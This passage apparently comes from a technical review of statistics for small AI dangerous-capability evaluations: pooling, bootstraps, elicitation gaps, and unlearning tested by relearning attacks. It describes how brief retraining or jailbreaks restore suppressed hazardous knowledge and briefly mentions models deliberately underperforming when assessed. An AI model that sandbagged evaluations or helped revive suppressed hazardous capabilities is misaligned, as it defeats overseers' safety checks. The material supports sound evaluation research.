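The last column gives the probability of seeing exactly 0 of 10 and 2 of 10 under each weight, with the average held at 10%. The results are nearly as likely under a weight of ten as under a single common rate, so the 5% estimate for the standard budget mostly reflects the analyst's choice of ten. The calculation also uses the same 20 runs twice, once to find the average and once to estimate each condition, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. A full hierarchical model addresses this double use by treating the average and the weight as unknowns with their own priors.

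### The hierarchical logistic model

Real evaluations have several tasks as well as several conditions, so the statistical model needs a term for each source of variation. It works with log-odds, because these can take any value while a success rate has to stay between 0 and 1:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model for testing a mitigation could look like this, with c for the condition, t for the task, and v for the version (0 before the mitigation and 1 after it):

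successes ~ Binomial(n, p)

logit(p) = α + β_c + τ_t + v × (δ + γ_c)

- **Repeated runs.** The n runs of one version on one task under one condition share the same p and differ only by chance.
- **Baseline.** α is the average log-odds of success before the mitigation.
- **Condition.** β_c is how much condition c helps or hinders the unmitigated model.
- **Task.** τ_t is how much easier or harder task t is than the average task.
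- **Model version.** δ is the average change that the mitigation produced.
- **Interaction.** γ_c is how much that change differs in condition c.

The β, τ and γ terms each come from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width the model estimates. A width of zero means complete pooling, and a very large width means treating each condition or task separately. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) similarly separate the noise between repeated runs from real differences between tasks.

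In the invented example, the 20 runs before the mitigation determine α and β but contain no information about γ. If the analyst lets γ vary freely, the estimates for the mitigated model are the raw 0% and 20%. If the analyst sets γ to zero, so that the mitigation reduces the odds of success by the same factor at both budgets, they become 7.3% and 12.7%. The unmitigated runs can therefore improve the estimate for the standard budget only to the extent that the mitigation works the same way at both budgets. The developer wants to know whether it does, and with only two conditions, the answer comes mostly from the prior on the width of γ.

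### What happened when AISI tried it

In *HiBayES* (2025), Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI introduced a framework and software for models of this kind. They say it gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and they demonstrate it on three sets of results.

One of these shows a benefit of hierarchical structure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A simple average over all the answers gives about 78%, because there are over five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model gives the two domains equal weight, which puts overall performance midway between them, at about 66%. A simple average would cause the same distortion in a set of dangerous-capability tests with many tasks that are cheap to run and a few that are expensive.

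The example closest to a small evaluation uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The researchers tested four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, and limited each task to ten runs because of the cost. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly, so they used a beta-binomial model, which fitted better because it lets each task's success rate vary around the value that the other terms predict. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

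These results support using hierarchical models for agent benchmarks, but they are weak evidence for the claim about fewer than 20 data points. Each task had only ten repeats, but the dataset contained 11,650 runs, and the statistical model could use all of them to estimate how much tasks and AI models typically differ. A developer with 40 runs has far less data for estimating this. The true success rates on GAIA were also unknown, so the better fit doesn't show that the estimates for individual tasks were accurate.

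The priors also need checking before reuse. In the two examples with question-and-answer benchmarks, the prior on the width of the differences between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about one percentage point around a success rate of 10%. With thousands of answers, the estimates for coding and reasoning still ended up far apart, so this did little harm. But in the invented example, a width of 0.1 and an average of 10% would give about 9.9% for the standard budget and 10.1% for the tenfold one, which practically erases the difference.

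Luettgau and colleagues defend using priors because they are explicit, so other researchers can criticise them. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior alone to see whether they look reasonable. This is a fair defence of stating assumptions, and such a check would reveal that a width of 0.1 rules out large differences between conditions. But several priors can pass the check and still lead to different conclusions after ten runs.

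One rule in the paper is risky for small evaluations. Under it, two models count as equivalent if the credible interval of one lies entirely inside that of the other. Suppose one model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and another in 1 of 3. With a uniform prior, the first interval runs from about 50% to 69% and the second from about 4% to 77%, so the two models would count as equivalent. But the second interval is wide because three runs reveal very little about that model, and this uncertainty shouldn't be treated as evidence of equivalence.

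### The comparison with the cluster bootstrap

The main alternative for grouped results is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the data and measuring how much the result changes. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions for grouped data. Applied to runs grouped by task, the cluster bootstrap draws whole tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every run of each task it draws. The hierarchical bootstrap then draws a random sample of the runs within each of those tasks, again allowing repeats, which makes it more conservative.

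*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compared hierarchical Bayesian models with the cluster bootstrap and with two methods that ignore how the data are grouped. Those two methods gave biased estimates, which could lead evaluators to see differences between models that weren't there. The cluster bootstrap took account of the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

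Stable estimates are useful, but they aren't necessarily accurate. When data are scarce, a strong prior keeps an estimate stable whether or not it is correct, and an analyst who always answered 10% would also be perfectly stable. The comparison is probably not independent. It uses the *HiBayES* package, and the programme of ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026), a workshop on such methods, lists the five researchers who developed the package.

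The bootstrap has a worse problem when every run failed. Each new sample then also consists only of failures, so the interval shrinks to 0%, as it does with the normal approximation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes adding an artificial group to the data, so that some of the samples include it. This has much the same effect as a prior worth a few imaginary runs, so even non-Bayesian methods need an assumption when there are no successes.

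### A trial with nine successes

The 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier shows what pooling can do with sparse results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks and randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

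The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is compatible with AI models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

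The researchers then fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, with partial pooling across tasks and a term for each participant's skill. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. Pooling thus changed the main result from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. People with AI models had done better on four of the five tasks, and those tasks had many more successes than the nine completed sequences.

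The estimate of 1.32 is probably better than 0.79 if AI assistance has broadly similar effects across the tasks, since nine successes are very little evidence. But the data barely support that assumption over its alternative. Hong and colleagues compared four statistical models by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Adding participants' skill improved the score by more than 50 points, while pooling across tasks improved it by only about 2, on scores with standard errors of around 16. The other models gave similar overall estimates but different ones for individual tasks.

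The pooled figure is therefore fairly robust as an average, but the estimates for individual tasks depend more on the choice of statistical model. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, and they describe it as post hoc. They are more confident about the upper end, and conclude that average effects above 2.6 times are unlikely. That conclusion applies only to a typical task and to AI models from mid-2025. Someone trying to cause harm would have to complete the whole sequence of tasks, and one task on which AI help made an unusually large difference could matter more than the average.

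### When one condition is the exception

A companion study of computer-based tasks shows how an average can conceal an exception. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. On one benchmark, however, the group with AI models scored 0.534 and the group without them scored 0.582, a difference that was not significant. This exception was less worrying than the average, but in a test of a mitigation the exception could easily be more worrying, because the mitigation might fail in one condition and work in many others.

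A report that lists only pooled estimates can make a serious failure of the mitigation look minor. In the earlier hypothetical, a developer tested a mitigated model on 20 tasks with ten runs each, and every run failed. Suppose instead that the model had succeeded four times on one task, so the average success rate across the 20 tasks is 2%. If the analyst gives this average a weight of 30 runs, the estimate for that task falls from 40% to 11.5%, which is below the 12.2% lower end of the exact interval for 4 successes in 10 runs.

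Supporters of pooling can answer that a good model would not use that weight. With 20 tasks, the data do provide evidence about which weight to use. The results are about 54 times as probable under a weight of one run as under a weight of 30, and a weight of one gives an estimate of 36.5% for the exceptional task. This answer is convincing when there are many tasks or conditions, but with only two, as the table above showed, the data can't correct a bad choice of weight.

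Another remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which allows for occasional large exceptions. Suppose the analyst keeps the weight of 30 but gives each task a 10% chance of being an exception whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The task with four successes is then almost certainly an exception, and its estimate rises to 39%. Tasks with no successes stay at about 1.6%.

This protects an exceptional task that has already had a successful run, but does little for one that hasn't. A task with a true success rate of 20% could still fail all ten runs, and it would then get the same reassuring 1.6% as the others, when the exact bound of 25.9% would be correct.

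The standard check is to repeat the analysis with different priors and degrees of pooling and report how much the answer changes. In the invented example, the estimate for the standard budget ranges from 0% with no pooling to 10% with complete pooling. That range is more informative than 5% alone, but it doesn't show which assumptions are right. This may not matter if the release decision would be the same at both ends of the range.

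No choice of prior corrects for tests that differ from actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that *HiBayES* does not explicitly describe how people will use the system and implicitly assumes that the test data represent that use. An attacker will look for the conditions in which the mitigation works worst, so an average over the developer's chosen conditions may understate the risk even if the statistics are sound.

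Pooled models may be most useful for deciding what to test next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own unknown rate and uses the posterior to choose which prompt to run next. This method needed fewer samples than spreading the runs evenly. In the invented example, a developer with 20 more runs could use the same idea to divide them between the two budgets. If all 20 were run at the standard budget and failed, the exact upper bound for that budget would fall from 25.9% to 9.5%, without any assumption about how similar the two conditions are.

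## The view that test conditions matter more than the number of runs

The upper bound and the pooled estimate are both ways to interpret the results of a given test. Some specialists think evaluators should first question the test's conditions. If a mitigation blocks a capability without removing it, the model will fail every run of a test that leaves the block in place, and more runs mostly confirm that the block holds against that test. On this view, an evaluator with a limited budget should try better prompts and tools, larger step budgets and further training before repeating the same test.

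### Suppression and removal

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that much of what researchers call unlearning changes a model's answers without removing what it has learned. Some methods lower the probability of particular outputs. Others overwrite one fact with another, train the model to decline, or scramble its internal activity on certain topics so that its answers become unreliable. Yoon, Jun and No would reserve the word "unlearning" for producing a model that is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data in question.

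On this view, wrong answers are weak evidence that a capability is gone. On WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, a fall in accuracy counts as success, and Yoon, Jun and No classify the test as a measure of suppression. They also point out that a lower score isn't always better. A model that never saw the material could still work out part of an answer from its other knowledge, so a score of zero may mean that something is blocking the answer.

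In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers made a small language model, Yi-6B, forget a set of facts, and its accuracy on them fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried to recover the facts with prompt attacks, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal), reminders in the prompt, and lower-precision storage of the model's weights. None of these restored any accuracy, but brief further training brought it back to 78.2%. An evaluator who had tried only the first four methods would have reported complete removal, and repeating them would probably not have changed the report.

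### What more runs cannot correct

Let e stand for the evaluator's elicitation procedure. The observed share of successes estimates p(e), the success rate under that procedure. Let e* be the best procedure that a competent person could use. The elicitation gap is then

b(e) = p(e*) − p(e)

If the evaluator uses the share from n independent runs as an estimate of p(e*), its mean squared error is

b(e)² + p(e) × (1 − p(e)) / n

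More runs shrink the second term, which is sampling error. They leave the first term, the bias from weak elicitation, exactly where it was.

A hypothetical mitigated model succeeds in 1% of runs with standard tools and 40% with better ones. A thousand runs with standard tools would produce about ten successes, giving an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. That estimate is precise, but it understates what the model can do with better tools by 39 percentage points. Ten runs with the better tools would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one success.

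If all thousand standard runs had failed, the 95% upper bound on p(e) would be 0.3%. But p(e*) could still be as high as 100%, unless the evaluator assumes a limit on how far the two can differ.

Supporters of this view sometimes say that a thousand weak tests can be worth less than one strong one. The likelihood ratio from Kaur's theory shows that this is true only when the weak tests would almost never detect the capability. Suppose that a surviving capability would succeed in 40% of strong runs but only 0.01% of weak ones, and that a removed capability never succeeds. One failed strong run then gives a ratio of 0.60 for "survives" against "removed", and a thousand failed weak runs give 0.90. Starting from even odds, the strong run lowers the probability of survival to 38%, and the weak runs lower it to 48%. But if a surviving capability would succeed in 0.1% of weak runs, a thousand failures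 would give a ratio of 0.37 and would be stronger evidence of removal than the single strong run.

The size of the gap varies by model and task. It isn't always small, since some tasks in AISI's work with Irregular were solved only at a larger token cap. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

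### A model of tests that miss

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the idea that tests give low estimates. The model places every level of danger on a single scale, with y_t as the AI system's true level. Tests for levels above y_t never detect danger, while tests for levels below it may detect the danger or miss it. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detected, so it can be lower than y_t but never higher.

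How far short it falls depends on the sensitivity r(u), the rate at which the tests detect danger around level u. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

Each stretch of the scale between y and the true level is another chance to detect more danger, and F(y) is the probability that all of them fail. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the average estimate settles at about 1/k below the true level, so halving the sensitivity doubles the shortfall.

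Their illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. The reported results for the weaker of two test suites match a sensitivity of 0.5. Even when the system's danger reaches 10, this suite has about an 8% chance, e^(−0.5 × 5), of never detecting that it crossed the threshold. If nobody builds good tests for levels above 6 and the sensitivity there drops to 0.1, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%. The better suite is four times as sensitive at lower levels, but if the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

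Among the reasons why sensitivity might fall, Bova and colleagues mention that a model may underperform on purpose when it is being assessed.

The model shows how a low estimate can arise, but it only weakly supports the view. Bova and colleagues assume that repeating an unchanged test gives the same result, so only new tests add information, which is close to what supporters of the view are trying to establish. The model also uses illustrative numbers, assumes no false positives, and relies on a single scale, which is a drastic simplification. When Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations, they found it hard to infer the sensitivity of any real test and concluded that their assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

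### How a relearning test works

A relearning test changes the model's weights, which prompts and tools do not. The evaluator briefly trains a copy of the mitigated model on related material and measures its accuracy during training, preferably on questions whose answers aren't in that material. If the mitigation only blocked the ability, a small change to the weights should restore it, whereas a model that lost the ability has to learn it again, which should take longer. The result is either the number of training steps needed to reach a set accuracy or the accuracy regained after a fixed number of steps.

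The settings of this retraining are themselves test conditions, and they can reverse the verdict. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, retrained models protected by ten earlier methods and measured how many steps each took to exceed 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and made three runs at each setting. These are some of their averages:

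| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected with TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 62% after 66 steps |
| Protected with RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 65% after 23 steps |
| Protected with ELM | 20% | 61% after 120 steps | 67% after 20 steps |
| Trained on filtered data | 41% | no result | 62% after 126 steps |
| Unprotected | 48% | 61% after 93 steps | 61% after 10 steps |

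TAR looks almost perfect at the lowest rate, where it and six other methods kept the model below 60% for all 510 steps. At the highest rate, each of the nine treated models passed 60% within 66 steps on average. An evaluator who made a hundred runs at the lowest rate would have been confidently wrong about TAR, and a few runs at the highest rate were enough to correct the mistake.

Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence. Models with a strong enough version of it broke down during retraining before they could regain the knowledge. The researchers then prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, with effort that grows in proportion to the size of the model. The defence therefore passed their tests but failed against a procedure the tests had not included.

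The point during retraining at which the evaluator measures recovery also matters. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had suggested that retraining restores forgotten content more strongly when the training material is closer to it in topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that BLUR's training sets differed in size, so the models had received different amounts of training, and that recovery rose and fell during training. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and reported the highest recovery at any step, most of the advantage of related material disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about the books. But taking the highest of several noisy measurements biases the result upwards, so any control model has to be measured the same way.

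### Safety training compared with unlearning

If safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse, while unlearning removes more of the underlying knowledge, relearning tests should show a difference between them. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found such a difference using 4,000 harmless questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They made models forget ten of the fictitious authors, then counted how often retraining brought back an author's exact full name. Models were far more vulnerable to retraining after safety training than after unlearning.

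However, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a study in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. The study concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than safety training, because both mainly obscure knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026) calls the question contested.

The findings may be compatible. A model treated with unlearning can resist retraining longer than a safety-trained one and still regain the ability quickly, as the nine treated models did. Unlearning may also work differently on facts about invented authors, which a model learned in one short stage of training, than on hazardous knowledge scattered through its original training data. The evidence so far doesn't justify assuming that an ability is gone because the developer used unlearning, and it doesn't establish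 how much unlearning helps.

### When nothing comes back

A failed relearning test is ambiguous too. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied the same retraining to eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each treated with a different unlearning method, and measured how much accuracy returned on WMDP's biology and computer security questions. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and the version treated with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Three other methods that had changed how the model handled the hazardous material but not ordinary text also allowed at least 6 points of recovery.

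The remaining six versions regained almost no accuracy, for two reasons. Unlearning had barely changed three of them, so they had little lost accuracy to regain, and their recovery was between −0.2 and 0.6 points. The other three regained between 0 and 1.2 points because unlearning had badly damaged them. Their accuracy on the hazardous questions had fallen to the level of guessing, but they had also lost much of their general ability. Someone who looked only at the recovery figures could have mistaken these three for the safest of the eleven.

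Evaluators need to know how the model performed on hazardous and ordinary tasks before retraining. The models they compare should also start retraining with similar accuracy, because a model that lost only five points in unlearning cannot regain thirty. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions with nearly identical accuracy after unlearning, then measures their knowledge after retraining using questions that were not part of the retraining data.

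### What a fast recovery proves

Retraining can uncover a hidden ability, but it can also teach a new one. In Rosati and colleagues' study, the target was 60% and even the unprotected model started at 48%, so some of the rise to 60% must have been new learning or better test-taking.

Evaluators can check whether retraining revived a leftover ability or taught it anew by giving the same training to a control model that never had the ability. In an invented example, brief retraining raises a mitigated model's accuracy from 25% to 55%. If the same retraining raises the control from 25% to 50%, new learning can account for 25 of the 30 points. If the control reaches only 30%, most of the recovery probably came from something the mitigation left behind.

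*UNO* (2025) used this control with image generators, comparing unlearned models with a model retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered less than the control on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces, so a fast return would have meant different things for digits and faces. Each figure came from a single retraining run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

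Large language models are too expensive to retrain from scratch for every test, and the available substitutes are imperfect. The model trained on filtered data in the table above comes closest. It took 126 steps at the highest learning rate, two to six times as many as the treated models, which suggests that the treated models had kept some of the capability. But it was a different base model, and its unfiltered counterpart didn't learn at the lower rates either, so part of its slowness may be unrelated to the missing data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) includes a control with random weights, but that control lacks too much to be a good comparison, since it has none of the general skills that help a trained model learn quickly.

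An easier check is to retrain the model on material that cannot teach it the answers. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, training on a secret itself restored it within one to three steps, which could in principle be very fast learning. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, could still detect the secret perfectly, which was separate evidence that it was still there. But when the researchers trained the edited model on background text that never mentioned the secret, the secret stayed hidden for all fifty steps.

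Yoon, Hong and colleagues ran a more telling version. One of their retraining sets asked about the forgotten authors' birthplaces and other details, and its answers contained their names. Another asked for the full names of different authors, so it shared only the wording of the test questions. The second set restored the forgotten names more reliably, although it contained none of them, so the model must have kept them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result for hazardous knowledge, in which retraining on biology also restored knowledge of computer security. Unrelated samples restored nothing in that study, unlike the ten unrelated examples in the survey, so the effect of unrelated data depends on the method and the model.

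For some decisions, it matters little whether training recovers a hidden ability or teaches a new one. Someone who has stolen a model's weights wants the ability, wherever it came from. If a model that never had the ability can learn it in 126 training steps, removing it perfectly from another model would delay a thief only slightly. The model that never had the ability is needed as a control to judge what the mitigation did, but the amount of training needed to regain the ability is more useful for judging the danger from a thief.

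### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

If the verdict depends so heavily on conditions, evaluators need some discipline in choosing them. AISI published its protocol on its *Science of Evaluations* blog in July 2025, after finding that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. It is a checklist for researchers, and several of its items bear directly on small tests:

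- **Baseline.** Researchers establish how the model performs without the new technique, so that they can tell how much the technique adds.
- **Type of analysis.** They identify what kind of analysis the experiment calls for, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one later.
- **Pilot study.** A small trial can reveal a broken tool or a badly worded instruction before the expensive runs begin.
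- **Data leakage.** They keep the tasks used for developing prompts separate from those used for measuring success. Otherwise the prompts may fit a handful of tasks and nothing else.
- **Negative results.** They report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which saves colleagues from repeating them.

Another part of the checklist covers what AISI calls elicitation craftsmanship, which includes finding and fixing gross failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying all the prompting techniques that could help. AISI treats the more intuitive of these as evolving norms. The protocol also relates elicitation to attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject expertise and access to computing power.

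The checklist makes a weak test less likely and easier to spot. Following it doesn't guarantee that a test was strong enough, because a team can complete every item and still not think of the technique that would have elicited the capability.

### Strong tests also have small samples

Better test conditions don't remove the problem of having few runs. Strong procedures are usually slower and more expensive, so evaluators tend to repeat them less. Rosati and colleagues made three runs per setting. If retraining restored an ability one time in five, it would fail in all three runs about half the time. An average of three runs can also be very rough. At the second-lowest learning rate, one method resisted retraining for an average of 223 steps, with a spread of ±248.

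Searching through many conditions creates the opposite error, an overestimate of the success rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of a prompt, with ten runs each, and the model's true success rate is 10% on all of them. There is a 77% chance that at least one version will succeed three or more times and seem to have tripled the rate. Those successes do show that the model can do the task, but the best-scoring version's measured rate is inflated. The evaluator has to measure it again with fresh runs, and the number of those runs matters as much as before.

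Measurements that take less computation than retraining might help to decide which models to retrain as a test. Ataee and Triantafillou found that the amount of internal change around the hazardous material before retraining had a rank correlation of 0.65 with later recovery, though across only eleven versions. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes an internal measure of how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is, which had a correlation of 0.33 with recovery after adjusting for differences in forgetting and general performance. This measure gave some indication of how much knowledge would return, but not of which facts. Neither correlation is strong enough for these measures to replace retraining.

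### Which conditions are enough

No list of test conditions is complete. When a test fails to elicit a capability, a critic can always say that the evaluator should have tried another prompt, a better tool or a different learning rate, and the critic will sometimes be right. Taken to its limit, this objection means that no test could support the claim that a capability is gone. The view therefore needs a rule for when to stop testing, and the most workable one is to limit the tests to methods that a particular kind of attacker would plausibly have the resources to use. A developer can then claim that the capability did not appear under any of those methods, and others can dispute that claim by naming a method that takes fewer resources.

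A relearning test is therefore most relevant to the risk from people who steal a model's weights or download public ones. For ordinary users, who can only write prompts, the four failed attempts on Yi-6B matter more than the retraining that succeeded, although Yoon, Jun and No note that rewording, translation or jailbreaks have often recovered supposedly forgotten content from other models. Customers who can train a company's model on their own data fall between these two groups. Yoon, Hong and colleagues warn that a service offering such training may block requests on a forbidden topic but still accept harmless-looking data whose sentence patterns bring the forgotten material back.

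The developer in the invented example therefore has to decide whom to guard against before choosing how to use 20 more runs. If the concern is customers who can't exceed the standard budget, runs at that budget are the most useful. If the concern is someone who might copy the weights, another 20 failures at the standard budget would add little. The developer would learn more by giving the same brief retraining to a copy of the mitigated model and to an earlier model that never had the ability, then running each ten times.

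## How much runs vary and how much each one adds

Most of the calculations so far have counted twenty runs as twenty independent pieces of evidence, but specialists disagree about whether they are. If a developer runs one hazardous task twenty times, the runs also share a scaffold, a computing environment and a scorer, so whatever makes the model fail once may make it fail every time. How much this matters depends on what causes the variation between runs, and on whether the developer wants to draw a conclusion about one task or many.

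### Where the variation comes from

Runs vary partly because a language model picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much runs vary, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination through the whole benchmark ten times. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change a token. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens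 and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory solved the task.

Six points is a sizable difference for scores that each average 500 runs. The typical standard deviation between passes was 1.5 points. If an agent succeeds a third of the time, its score from one run on each of ten such tasks would have a standard deviation of about 15 points.

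The choice of scaffold can affect scores more than chance variation between runs does. Devstral-2, one of the three models, solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. More runs with the weaker scaffold would not have revealed this elicitation gap.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied several parts of an agent at once, including its instructions, its time limit and the underlying model. They ran each of 432 configurations five times on each of four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration, and the rest was between configurations. A wider range of configurations would probably have lowered the 54% figure. Runs of the same configuration often differed even in whether the agent finished in time. On an RNA folding task, 72%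 of the configurations finished in some of their five runs but not in others.

The computing environment also adds variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Going from the strictest limit to no limit cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the success rate by 6 percentage points. Tripling the strictest limit removed most of the errors but barely changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Going from there to no limit raised the success rate by almost 4 points but cut errors by only 1.6 points, so the extra resources were letting the model use solutions that the tighter limits had ruled out.

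At an error rate of 5.8%, ten independent runs have a 45% chance of including at least one crash. If the evaluator records a crash as a failure, the mitigation may look more effective than it is. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but they did not measure the effect. Twenty runs launched together may all be affected by the same slow server, which is a reason to spread them over several days.

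### Why five tries fall short of 88%

DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt with one of the scaffolds. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, five independent attempts would solve about 88% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.656^5) and 0.5% of tasks all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times.

Success rates differ across tasks, so it is wrong to assume a common rate. The agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and repeating either kind mostly gives the same result. An evaluator who runs one task ten times may learn a lot about that task but very little about other tasks.

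### Splitting the variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the mathematics for this. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger collection, and splits the variance of the scores into two parts. For tasks scored as success or failure, let p_i be the success rate on task i and p the average over all tasks. Then

B = the variance of p_i between tasks

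W = the average of p_i × (1 − p_i), the variance between runs of the same task

B + W = p × (1 − p)

With m runs on each of t tasks, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/m) / t

Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only W/m. Once W/m is much smaller than B, further repeats make almost no difference.

In Miller's example, the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and running it six times cuts it by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two thirds, but quadrupling the number of tasks would cut it by three quarters.

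DeepSWE-preview's results allow a rough estimate of the same split. Every pass used the same 500 tasks, so the standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes reflects only W, which is therefore about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23, so roughly half of it lies between tasks.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to eliminate W, the variance between runs on the same question. In an example with true-or-false questions, doing so reduces W to zero but triples B, the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and repeating runs no longer reduces it. Changing the temperature can also alter the ability being tested. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

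Miller also provides a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups, which accounts for the correlation between scores within a group. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages and 1.10 for another reading benchmark.

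Repeated runs of one task also form a related group, so the same correction applies to them. However, when no run shows the capability, the correction gives a standard error of zero, as the normal approximation does.

### The effective number of runs

The correlation within a task, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

ρ = B / (B + W)

It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model, and 1 if each task gives the same result every time. For n runs in total, with m on each task, the variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average:

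effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment with AI coding tools, applies the same correction to repeated trials of its editing tasks.

Suppose a developer runs two tasks ten times each and ρ is 0.5. The twenty runs then count as 20/5.5, or about 3.6, independent runs. If they all fail, putting 3.6 into the upper-bound formula gives 56%, compared with 13.9% for twenty independent runs.

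This is only an approximation, because the effective number is based on the variance of an average, and the probability of a clean record also depends on how success rates are distributed across tasks. If they follow a beta distribution, a standard smooth curve for rates between 0 and 1, the bound for the same ρ is about 44%. If the model can't do some tasks at all and does each of the others 82% of the time, the bound is about 63%. All three figures are far above 13.9%.

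Repeated runs of one task never provide more information than 1/ρ independent runs, however many the evaluator does. When ρ is 0.5, that limit is two independent runs.

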